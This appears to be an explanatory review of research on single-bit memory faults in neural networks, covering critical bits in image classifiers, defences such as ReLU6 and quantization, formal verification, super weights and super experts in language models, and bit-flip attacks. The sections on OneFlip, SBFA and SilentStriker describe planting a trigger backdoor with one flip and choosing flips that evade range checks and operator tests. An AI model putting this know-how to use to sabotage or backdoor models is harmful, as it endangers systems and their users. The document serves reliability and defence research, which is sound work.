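Two common training techniques, dropout and batch normalization, made the weights smaller but lowered the vulnerable share by at most 6.3 percentage points. Even a weight of 0.001 becomes about 3.4 × 10³⁵ when its highest exponent bit flips, so smaller weights should offer little protection.

Developers often build a classifier from a public one by keeping its early layers and training a new final layer. Hong and colleagues did this with VGG16 for traffic signs and with ResNet50 for flowers. Every vulnerable weight they found in the retained layers was also vulnerable in the new network. Products from different companies that started from the same public classifier could therefore share critical bits, and anyone could find those bits by studying that classifier.

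They also simulated Rowhammer flips at uncontrolled positions in the memory of a program running VGG16, using records of real flips from 12 sets of memory chips, with 25 runs for each set. On average, the network lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in 15.6 of the 25 runs, though the number ranged from 24 for one set to one for another. In that one run, a single flip removed 99.9% of the accuracy. Only six of the 300 runs crashed the program, so an operator who relied on crashes as a warning would have missed almost every failure.

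### Limiting what a flip can do

Limiting activations should help if the danger comes from huge activations. ReLU6 is ReLU with any value above 6 reduced to 6, and a developer can substitute it for ReLU in a trained network without retraining. Hong and colleagues tried this on two ImageNet networks. They also tried giving each layer its own limit, equal to the largest activation they had observed in that layer.

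| Network | Function | Accuracy without faults | Weights with a critical bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ReLU | 56.5% | 47.3% |
| AlexNet | ReLU6 | 39.8% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | Limit set per layer | 56.5% | 5.3% |
| VGG16 | ReLU | 64.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG16 | ReLU6 | 38.6% | 11.7% |
| VGG16 | Limit set per layer | 64.3% | 12.1% |

Replacing ReLU with ReLU6 cut the share of AlexNet's weights that were vulnerable from 47% to 3%, but it also cut the undamaged network's accuracy by 30% in relative terms, three times the loss that the study counts as a failure. The network had learned to use activations above 6, and ReLU6 caps them. Setting the limit per layer looks much better, since it kept the accuracy and still protected most of the vulnerable weights. A small MNIST network trained with ReLU6 from the start also kept its accuracy, at 98%, with 1.4% of its weights vulnerable. None of these limits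 protects the last layer, which has no ReLU to replace.

Quantization limits how much a fault can change a weight. In LeNet5, using 8-bit weights reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 49% to zero, while accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 99.0%. A more extreme version, which stored most weights as −1 or 1, left 1.0% vulnerable, mostly in the first and last layers. The study's introduction gives 1–2% for the two methods together, which does not quite match its results. The zero is encouraging, but it comes from one small network on an easy task and does not establish a general result for 8-bit models.

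### What later tests confirmed and corrected

Later testing supports the importance of the highest exponent bit. In *Bi-LORD*, Azziz, Ruospo and colleagues (2025) flipped 600 randomly chosen bits at each of the 32 positions in a LeNet-5 network, testing each flip on 500 images. At least half of the flips in the highest exponent bit caused a large loss of accuracy, which is consistent with the 47% from 2019. Flips elsewhere had little or no effect, apart from a few outliers. Flips in the four exponent bits below the top one usually shrank the weight to almost zero, and the network was mostly unaffected.

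They repeated the test with posits, an alternative number format whose fields vary in length, and found two dangerous bit positions instead of one, one of which was the sign bit. Some flips that made a posit smaller also did harm, all of them in biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. The ranking of bits therefore depends on the number format and may not hold for another.

Even in ordinary floating point, the sign bit can matter more than the 2019 results suggest. Hong and colleagues reported that sign flips could not cause severe damage, but for the ImageNet networks they had flipped only the highest exponent bit. Yan, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the worst single flip of each type in ResNet56, which sorts small images into 100 classes:

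| Bit flipped | First layer | Early middle | Central | Late middle | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit | 70.2 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| Sign bit | 28.1 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

*Largest loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from one flip in ResNet56.*

A loss of 70 points leaves this network at about 1% accuracy, the level of guessing. The worst sign flip lowered accuracy by 28 points, although it only negated one weight. That weight was in the first layer, which is convolutional and so applies the same few weights at every position in the image. The layer has only about 400 weights, so each has a large effect. According to Yan and colleagues, an error there also spreads more widely before it reaches the output, and the ReLUs on the way are less likely to remove all of it.

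This concentration makes partial protection attractive. Yan and colleagues report that an error-correcting code could reduce the worst loss from a sign flip from 28% to 0.27% by adding an average of 0.24 bits per weight. Keeping three copies of every 32-bit weight would add 64 bits per weight.

It is less clear whether early layers are always the weak point. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) describe tests of bits stuck permanently at 0 or 1 in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*. They count a fault as unsafe if it changes the network's top answer for an image or shifts its confidence in that answer by more than 5%. In a network similar to LeNet, convolutional layers had about 50% more unsafe faults than fully connected layers, the basic kind in which every input feeds every output. In Tiny YOLO, which locates objects in photographs, only the first layer stood out. Exponent bits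 caused all the unsafe faults in both networks.

Ruospo and colleagues conclude that engineers have to analyse each network separately, and that even updating the weights could change the result. Hong and colleagues' results suggest less need for caution, because the share of vulnerable weights is nearly constant at 40–50%. Both findings can hold if that share is fairly stable while the location of the vulnerable weights and the severity of the damage vary.

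### What a sample can show

The larger networks in these studies have too many bits to test completely, so the results depend on fault injection (deliberately changing bits in a test) at random positions. Ruospo and colleagues choose the number of tests n with a standard formula:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

Here N is the number of possible faults and e is the margin of error. The value of t is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and p is a guess at the share of harmful faults. Setting p to 0.5 is the cautious choice, because it gives the largest sample. When N is very large, the formula approaches

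t² p(1 − p) / e² = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604

for a margin of one percentage point. The size of the network hardly matters. One layer of their LeNet-like network has 153,600 possible faults and needs 9,039 tests, while another has about 205 million and needs 9,604. At their speed of 47 milliseconds per image and 37 images per fault, the sample for the larger layer takes under five hours. Testing every fault in it would take about 11 years.

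The margin of error is narrower than one point for a rare outcome. If 1.5% of sampled faults are harmful, 9,604 tests give a margin of about a quarter of a point. The same calculation gives a margin of about 0.7 points for each draw of 20,000 weights in the 2019 study, so random sampling of the weights cannot explain the gap between InceptionV3 at 41% and DenseNet161 at 49%.

These margins account for the choice of faults but not the choice of images. Ruospo and colleagues used 37 images of digits for one network and seven photographs for the other. One photograph, a crowded picture of horses, had clearly more unsafe faults than the rest, and in one case the damaged network reported a single sheep. A different set of seven photographs could have changed the result by much more than one point.

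When n tests find no harmful fault, the result only limits how common such faults can be. If the true share of harmful faults is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A thousand clean flips therefore give the earlier limit of 0.3%, and 9,604 clean flips would lower it to about 0.03%.

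If exactly one bit in a model is critical, a random sample of n of its N bits includes it with probability n/N, so a 95% chance of finding it requires testing 95% of the bits. Testing only the bit positions most likely to cause harm is far more efficient. Hong and colleagues could skip 31 of every 32 bits in the ImageNet networks because complete tests on MNIST had shown which position did most of the harm. However, this shortcut would have missed a sign flip like the one in ResNet56.

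### Proving that no flip changes the answer

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that checks networks with 4-bit or 8-bit weights without testing each flip. The user supplies an image and may also allow small changes to its pixels. The tool then tries to prove that the network gives every permitted version of the image the same label, whichever weight or bias contains the flipped bit.

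BFAVerifier handles all the possible flips of a parameter together by replacing the parameter with a range of values. In an example from the paper, a 4-bit weight holds −1, stored as 1111, with a scale factor of 1/7. With an input of 1, it produces a score of −0.14, which is below the rival score of 0. One flip can turn the weight into −2, −3, −5 or 7. The tool separates negative from positive values, which gives one range from −5 to −2 and another containing only 7. Over the negative range, the score stays between −0.71 and −0.29, so one calculation shows that none of those three flips changes the network's answer. With the value 7, the score rises to 1 and the answer changes.

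The same method also covers changes to the image. If the two numbers fed into this small network can each vary by 0.1, the input to the weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The score over the negative range then lies between −0.79 and −0.26, and the three flips are still harmless.

In a deeper network, the tool carries upper and lower limits from layer to layer. The limits are deliberately wide, so the true values always lie inside them. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case, the parameter is safe. If it does not, the flip may be dangerous or the limits may be too loose, so the tool cuts the range in half and tests each half. In a test on 8-bit networks, this took about 15 hours of GPU time, compared with 488 hours for checking each flip separately.

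For parameters still undecided after this step, BFAVerifier writes the whole problem as a set of linear equations and inequalities, including an unknown for each possible flip that can only be 0 or 1. A standard solver then searches for a flip and an image that together change the label, or proves that there are none. This search is exact but can be very slow, because the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

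Zhang and colleagues gave each task an hour by default and allowed flips of up to one, two or four bits within a single parameter. On small MNIST networks with 8,000 to 52,000 parameters, the tool settled all 2,160 tasks. Settling a task can mean finding a harmful flip, however, as the detailed results show:

| Networks | Tasks | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
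| Small MNIST networks (8-bit, unchanged image, one flip) | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| MNIST networks with 110,000–130,000 parameters | 720 | 612 | 20 | 88 |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance networks | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

The results for the small networks differ from those for the 8-bit LeNet5, in which no flip was critical, mainly because the studies used different failure criteria. Hong and colleagues required a 10% loss of accuracy over the whole test set, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted a single changed label. One flip can easily change the label for one image and leave nearly all the others correct.

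The collision-avoidance networks are research versions of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn. Each task was to prove that a safety property survives any permitted flip in one parameter. For most tasks, the tool found a flip that breaks the property, even though it had proved at least 98% of the parameters safe on average. If such a network were an aircraft's only safeguard against a catastrophic collision, it would be hard to reconcile with the aviation rule against single failures. A designer could use the result to protect only the few parameters that the tool had not proved safe.

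The method reaches its limit on fairly small networks. All 88 undecided tasks on the mid-sized MNIST networks involved the largest permitted changes to the image. Tasks on networks with 1.2 million to 6.1 million parameters did not finish within the hour, and one task on a network with about 1.2 million parameters took roughly 14 hours. An 8-billion-weight language model is more than 1,000 times larger than the biggest network tested.

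The proofs also apply only to the chosen images and their close neighbours, and they assume that only one parameter is damaged. They do not cover flips in the scale factor shared by a whole layer. For networks that use smoother activation functions than ReLU, such as the sigmoid, only the range calculation is available, so some tasks remain undecided. Zhang and colleagues leave floating-point weights to future work. They argue that networks with such weights are so easy to disable that it makes more sense to look for harmful flips than to try to prove that there are none.

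### When accuracy does not reveal the harm

A flip that affects only a few inputs may barely change average accuracy. Hong and colleagues searched three small networks for flips that would give one chosen image a chosen wrong label while reducing accuracy by less than 5%. These flips were rarer than critical ones, but the CIFAR10 version of AlexNet had thousands of weights with such flips for some pairs of classes.

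In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues extend this from one image to a whole category of images with an attack called OneFlip. It creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. In tests on four image collections, including traffic signs and ImageNet, one flip made the network give the attacker's chosen label to an average of 99.6% of images with the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of 0.06%, too little to count as a failure under the 10% criterion.

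The attacker must know the model's weights and be able to run a program on the same machine. A particle strike could flip the same bit by accident, but ordinary images would be very unlikely to contain the trigger, so it matters little that the accuracy criterion ignores such bits when faults are random. But the criterion would also classify a bit as safe when an attacker could flip it to make a car misread a road sign. The flip resembles a latent fault because it has no visible effect until an image containing the trigger arrives.

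OneFlip works on networks with 32-bit floating-point weights. Li and colleagues report that earlier attacks of this kind targeted quantized networks and needed roughly 10 to 100 flips. Quantization may therefore make a backdoor harder to create, as well as limiting accidental damage. Li and colleagues also note that error-correcting memory makes Rowhammer more difficult, but most consumer machines lack it.

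Comparing the stored weights with a trusted copy would reveal the flip regardless of its effect on accuracy. A range check might miss it, because the altered weight can still have an ordinary value. Testing the network's behaviour is harder, because the tester would have to search through possible triggers as well as possible bits. BFAVerifier would not solve this problem, even for a small quantized network, unless the marked image lay within the small region the user chose to check.

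## Language models that depend on one weight

In the image classifiers, almost every critical flip made a weight enormous, and flips that shrank a weight to nearly zero did little harm. Some language models, however, fail if one particular weight becomes zero. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one such weight to zero in Llama-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights, and the model began to produce gibberish. They call this kind of weight a super weight.

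### One weight against 7,000

Yu and colleagues measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text and its average accuracy on seven sets of questions. The tests were zero-shot, meaning the prompts contained no worked examples.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 largest other weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
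| Super weight set to zero, lost activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Removing the 7,000 other weights lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, even though some were larger than the super weight. A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

Yu and colleagues write in their abstract, revised in July 2025, that perplexity rises by three orders of magnitude and accuracy falls to the level of guessing. Both claims are slightly too strong for Llama-7B, though they fit other models better. Llama-7B's perplexity rose about 214-fold, just over two orders of magnitude, and guessing would score about 29% on average across these seven tests.

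Yu and colleagues list super weights for nine models. Llama-7B, two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B have one each. The others have two to four, except Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has six. All of the super weights are in down-projection matrices. Yu and colleagues also write that super weights are always in an early layer, but their list includes one in layer 24 of the 32 in OLMo-7B.

### How one weight affects every word

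Each layer of these models has two parts. The attention part lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. The feed-forward part uses three tables of weights, called the gate, up and down projections:

output = (σ(x W_gate) ⊙ x W_up) W_down

Here x is the token's row of activations, σ is a simple function similar to ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two rows number by number. The first two tables turn x into a longer row h. The down-projection then turns h into a row of the original length, where each number is a weighted sum of the numbers in h.

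Multiplying the gate and up rows sometimes produces one very large number in h. As an invented example, suppose that number is 1,000 and is multiplied by a weight of 0.75, while the other terms in the sum add up to 2. The output is then 752, and nearly all of it comes from one weight. Yu and colleagues call such an output a super activation.

In Llama-7B, the super activation appears in layer 2 and keeps the same position and nearly the same size through the rest of the model, whatever the prompt. It lasts because skip connections add each layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input, and later layers add comparatively small numbers to the activation's value of 752. Setting the super weight to zero reduces the super activation by 75%.

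Sun et al. had already found, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, that some activations are up to 100,000 times larger than others and hardly depend on the input. They concluded that the model uses these activations as constants, much like biases. Yu et al. traced them to individual weights.

Removing a model's super weight makes very common words and punctuation more probable. In Llama-7B, averaged over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, while a full stop became about five times as probable and a comma about ten times. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%.

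To test whether the missing activation explains all of the damage, Yu and colleagues left the super weight at zero and restored the super activation in the layer where it first appears. They report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also act in other ways, perhaps through its effect on other tokens. The true figure may be lower, because two of the seven restored scores match the undamaged model's to two decimal places, which looks more like a copying error than a perfect recovery. On the other five tests, the recovery is about 31%.

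Making a super weight larger does no comparable harm. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3 and found that some increases slightly improved accuracy.

### Finding a super weight in one pass

Testing every weight in Llama-7B by deleting it would take more than 200 years at one second per weight. Yu and colleagues locate a critical weight with only one run of the model on one prompt. They record the largest input and the largest output of the down-projection in every layer and look for a layer where both are abnormally large. The positions of that input and output identify the weight's two coordinates. They set the weight to zero and repeat the search until the large activations have mostly gone.

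Like a fault tree, the method works backwards from an abnormal value to its cause. It depends on the same weight standing out for every prompt. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested this in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, using 1,000 passages of text and the small open model OLMo-1B. Nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in every passage, and another 49 did so in only some of them. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model. Either the other seven constant positions matter much less or the original search missed some, so a weight that produces a spike is a candidate that still has to be confirmed by deleting the weight.

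### Deletion by a single bit flip

These experiments set weights to zero in software, but a single bit flip in memory can have practically the same effect. This follows from arithmetic on the number formats, not from a reported experiment.

The invented super weight of 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so in BF16 its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110. The second-highest bit counts for 64, so clearing it leaves 62. This multiplies the weight by 2⁻⁶⁴, reducing it to about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Its contribution to the sum falls from 750 to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, too small to have any effect. The same flip shrinks any BF16 weight with a magnitude between 2⁻⁶³ and 2, which covers practically all weights of ordinary size.

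| Exponent bit flipped in BF16 | Factor | 0.75 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest (0 to 1) | 2¹²⁸ | 2.6 × 10³⁸ |
| Second (1 to 0) | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Third (1 to 0) | 2⁻³² | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Fourth (1 to 0) | 2⁻¹⁶ | 0.000011 |
| Fifth (1 to 0) | 2⁻⁸ | 0.0029 |

Four of these flips remove more than 99% of the weight. In FP16, clearing the second-highest exponent bit divides 0.75 by 256, which probably has about the same effect as deleting the weight. The problem can also occur in INT8. A large weight stored as 120 (01111000) becomes −8 (11111000) when its top bit flips, so it loses nearly all its magnitude and changes sign.

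A random fault is very unlikely to hit one of these bits. Seven billion 16-bit weights contain 112 billion bits, so if four of them can delete the only super weight, a random flip has a 1 in 28 billion chance of doing so. The corresponding chance of hitting any critical bit in LeNet5 was about 1 in 68. At the invented rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹ FIT per bit used earlier, the four bits would add less than 2 × 10⁻⁸ FIT. (This leaves out flips that make some other weight enormous.)

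Those odds matter much less to a deliberate attacker, because the locations of super weights in popular open models are public. Yu and colleagues found that the super weights of Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B stayed in the same places after the developers trained the models to follow instructions. As with the image classifiers, products built on the same open model could therefore share a single point of failure.

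Some protections that suit image classifiers would not work here. A limit on activations cannot restore a large value that has been lost, and a limit set too low would itself remove the super activation. A check for NaN or extremely large numbers would not detect a weight of 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

Two spare copies of six 16-bit super weights would take up only 24 bytes, and software could compare the three versions and restore any that differed. Yu and colleagues already store super weights separately so that they can compress the other weights to 4 bits and then put the super weight back at 16-bit precision. For fault protection, the copies would need to be in different parts of memory, and they would protect only the super weights.

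Retraining can also restore a lost weight. In *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026), light fine-tuning brought the super weight of Llama 2 7B back to within 0.0001 of its original value. Reloading the weights is simpler and restores the value exactly.

### How many models have one

Subramanian and colleagues ran the broadest direct test, deleting weights in ten models. For five models, they used published super weight locations. They had no such list for the other five, so they deleted the two largest down-projection weights in each.

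| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 published | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 published | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 published | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 published | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 published | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-9B | 2 largest in each | almost unchanged | almost unchanged |

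ARC-Easy is a set of four-choice science questions, so guessing scores about 25%. All five models with published locations collapsed, which is strong confirmation from a separate team, but only the Mistral-7B result involves a single weight. Deleting two weights together shows that the pair is a cut set, but one of them might be harmless, or both might have to fail.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude from the five unaffected models that the effect is not universal. They may be right, but this test is weak evidence. Yu and colleagues had already deleted thousands of large weights from Llama-7B without much harm, so deleting two would probably miss a super weight if there was one. All ten models also date from 2024 or earlier, although the study is dated July 2026.

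*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) offers somewhat better evidence about Llama-3.1-8B because it targeted the channel (one fixed position in the row of activations) with the highest values. Removing that channel caused only a minor loss on a small set of mathematics problems. The same test made LLaDA-8B, which unlike Llama generates text by diffusion, repeat itself endlessly. A channel depends on many weights, so the LLaDA result does not show that one weight could cause the collapse.

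Very large activations seem to be more common than proven super weights. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* reports tokens with extremely large activations in almost all contemporary language models. A model could produce these activations through several redundant weights, in which case losing one might have little effect.

### Critical neurons that fail as a group

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for small groups of neurons (individual activations) that a model cannot do without. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their values changed. They then masked (set to zero) the top-ranked neuron, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

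In 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. Qin and colleagues' slides for the 2026 ICLR conference give the range as 3 to 10, which is right for 15 of the models. Most of the neurons were in down-projections in the first or last layers. The rise in perplexity of up to 20 orders of magnitude reported in the abstract occurred in Gemma-7B. In the 72-billion-weight model that the abstract also mentions, masking three neurons raised perplexity about 2,200-fold.

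For two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues also masked every possible subset of the four critical neurons:

| Neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

By the tenfold criterion, the four neurons form a minimal cut set, and none of them is a single point of failure. But under the 1% limit on perplexity that Mubarik and colleagues used, masking any one of the four would count as a failure in the smaller model.

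It also makes a super weight less likely in these two models, at least among the weights that feed these neurons, because masking a neuron removes the contribution of every weight that feeds it. For the other 19 models, the search only shows that the whole group is sufficient. It always masks neurons in ranked order, so it could miss a smaller sufficient group.

Three models of about 70 billion weights scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks after masking. The scoring for at least one of these, MMLU-Pro, accepted only answers in one fixed wording. Guessing among its ten options would score about 10%, so a zero means the model could no longer write an answer in the required form. Multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities of given answers don't require the model to write one, which may be why OLMo-7B still scored 60.5% on ARC-Easy despite a perplexity of 42,024.

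### Super experts

Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This design may spread the risk, since most experts are idle at any moment.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, a paper also presented at ICLR 2026, found that a few experts are nevertheless indispensable. They identified these "super experts" by the extreme outputs of their down-projections and disabled them:

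| Model | Super experts | Average score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 → 4.0 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 → 1.8 | 3.33 → 5.18 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 → 43.9 | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 → 49.4 | 3.84 → 6.23 |

Disabling the same number of random experts had almost no effect. The first two models took harder tests than the others, mostly long problems in mathematics and programming. On easier tests without reasoning, Qwen3's score fell only from 70.2 to 55.0 with the same three experts disabled. In a long solution, an error is more likely to make the final answer wrong, and the damaged model usually repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

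DeepSeek-R1 shows the risk of relying on perplexity alone. It lost nearly all its ability to solve problems, but its perplexity rose by only 56%, far below the tenfold threshold that Qin and colleagues used.

The mechanism resembles the one in Llama-7B, but in Qwen3 it builds up over three layers. In each of these layers, the router sends the first token strongly towards one super expert, and the experts' outputs add up to a very large activation. Much of the attention in later steps then goes to that token, which Su and colleagues call an attention sink. Disabling the super experts cut the attention the token received by about 90%.

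An expert contains many weights, so these results do not show that one weight is enough. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a blog post for the company Ceramic AI, reports tests of individual weights in four mixture-of-experts models. All four had candidate super weights, but only Qwen3 lost the ability to write coherent text when Wesel deleted its candidates. Qwen3's three super weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified.

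Wesel suggests that training usually spreads work evenly among experts, which discourages dependence on one weight. Qwen3 balances the work over larger batches of text, which allows its experts to specialise more. The post presents this as an untested hypothesis.

The test has not been peer reviewed, and it measured accuracy on only 570 questions. The candidates came from a single prompt, even though Wesel found that some spikes disappeared when averaged over 100 prompts. In the models that still worked after the deletions, some large activations remained, so the search may have missed their true source. In Qwen3, all three weights were deleted together, so it is unclear whether any one of them is a single point of failure.

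Wesel's examples of incoherent text also come from an unusually random sampling setting. At ordinary settings, the damaged Qwen3 often ended its reply immediately.

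## Language models that fail after one bit flip

Deleting weights reveals the ones a language model needs, but not those that hardly matter at their normal value and do great harm at another. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) searched for critical bits by flipping them, and found at least one in each of seven models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion weights. These models included the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Subramanian and colleagues had deleted the two largest down-projection weights from the base version with almost no effect.

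### One flip in seven models

Guo and colleagues used two tests: MMLU, a set of four-choice questions in 57 subjects, and SST-2, in which the model labels a sentence as positive or negative. They counted a bit as critical if its flip took accuracy below the level of guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2. These are the results for MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy in BF16, before and after one flip | Critical bits found, BF16 | Critical bits found, INT8 weights only | Critical bits found, whole INT8 model |
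|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% → 0% | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% → 0% | 53 | 2 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% → 0% | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% → 0% | 38 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% → 0% | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 72% → 0% | 22 | none | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68% → 0% | 52 | 2 | 4 |

Across the two tasks, one flip was enough to make the model fail in all 14 BF16 tests and in 11 of the 14 tests limited to INT8 weights. The exceptions were Gemma3-12B on both tasks and Qwen3-4B on SST-2, which took three to seven flips. The quantization software leaves some small tables, such as biases and normalization weights, in floating point. When the search included those tables, one flip was enough in every INT8 test.

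Guo and colleagues conclude that a larger model does not necessarily have more critical bits. However, they support this by comparing Qwen3-4B, which has 15 critical bits, with Qwen3-14B, which has 40, and in that pair the larger model has more. The smallest model, which has 53, would have been a better example.

In the Llama model, many of the critical bits were in the down-projection matrix of layer 1. A search that excluded this matrix still found 18 critical bits, mostly in the down-projection of layer 0. In Gemma3-12B, the critical bits were concentrated in layers 11 to 17. Protecting one matrix would therefore not be enough, and the matrices that need protection differ between models.

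### Ranking faults by their gradient

Testing every bit of a 14-billion-weight model is out of the question, so Guo and colleagues rank the possible faults before testing any. They use the gradient g, which is the rate at which the model's loss (its average error on some examples) changes as a weight changes. For a small change Δw, the change in loss is approximately

ΔL ≈ g × Δw

Engineers call this a first-order estimate, because it treats the loss as a straight line near the current weight. The score for a weight is the size of its gradient times the largest change that one flip can make:

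score = |g| × max |Δw|

The maximum covers only flips that keep the weight between the smallest and largest values in its layer. Guo and colleagues set this limit so that a range check would not detect the flip and huge values would not stop the program with a numerical error.

For example, a BF16 weight might be 0.01 in a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1. Flipping the highest exponent bit would give about 3.4 × 10³⁶, which is outside that range. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.01, a change of 0.02. Flipping the third-lowest exponent bit multiplies the weight by 16, giving 0.16. This change of 0.15 is the largest the rule allows. If the gradient is 2, the score is 0.3.

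No permitted change can exceed the layer's full range, so a weight's score cannot exceed its gradient times that range. The search checks the weights in each layer in order of gradient size, largest first, and moves to the next layer once this limit falls below the 100th-best score so far. In Qwen3-14B, this reduced the number of scores to calculate from 14.8 billion to 15,569. The program then flips each of the 100 top-ranked bits in turn and measures accuracy. The whole search took about 18 minutes on one GPU.

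The ranking is crude. A straight-line estimate is reliable only for small changes, and multiplying a weight by 16 is a large one. Training also pushes the average gradient towards zero, so the estimate is least informative for a well-trained model. The score also leaves out the sign of the predicted change, so a flip that should reduce the loss can rank as high as one that should increase it. The critical bits that Guo and colleagues report are still valid because they tested each one, but the search could easily miss others.

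### What an accuracy of zero means

Guo and colleagues measure each accuracy on only 100 questions and report the best of three runs. The sample is small enough that the undamaged INT8 version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 63% in one row of their results and 73% in another, but sampling error of this size cannot explain a fall from about 70% to zero. Reporting the best run is reasonable for showing that a critical bit exists, although it does not show how often the search would find one.

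Guessing cannot explain the zeros either, because the chance of guessing wrong on all 100 four-choice questions is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³. The scoring required an exact match with the reference answer, so the zeros, like those that Qin and colleagues reported, suggest that the output was in the wrong form. They provide little evidence about how much knowledge the models retained.

Other tests support this reading. Guo and colleagues used a standard evaluation tool to test flips found on MMLU on a second benchmark, ARC-Easy. Accuracy fell from 79% to 32% in the Llama model and from 83% to 41% in Qwen3-8B, both still above the 25% expected from guessing. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that require a written solution, accuracy fell to zero for both models.

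Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Ghosting Your LLM*, used the same evaluation tool throughout, with a perplexity of at least 100 as their failure criterion. The table gives the number of flips they needed:

| Model | FP16 | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | not reported | 6 | not reported |

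After the flips, accuracy on MMLU was between 22.9% and 26.6%, close to guessing. The INT8 and INT4 columns show that quantized language models can still fail after one flip, although no single flip was critical in the 8-bit version of LeNet5.

In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) say that earlier bit-flip attacks are prone to discovery because they produce unnatural text. They designed an attack that lowers task performance while keeping the text natural. An operator who regularly ran a few test prompts would probably catch the failures that Guo and colleagues produced, but could miss a failure that leaves the text natural.

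### Why the counts are too low

The critical-bit counts in *SBFA* are lower bounds because the program tested at most 100 candidates per search and only one bit per weight. Different searches also give different results. Almalky and colleagues needed six flips to make the INT8 version of Qwen3-8B fail, but Guo and colleagues found single bits that were enough. An earlier search needed three flips for a Llama 3 model in which Guo and colleagues found 39 critical bits. Failing to find a critical bit is therefore weak evidence that a model has none.

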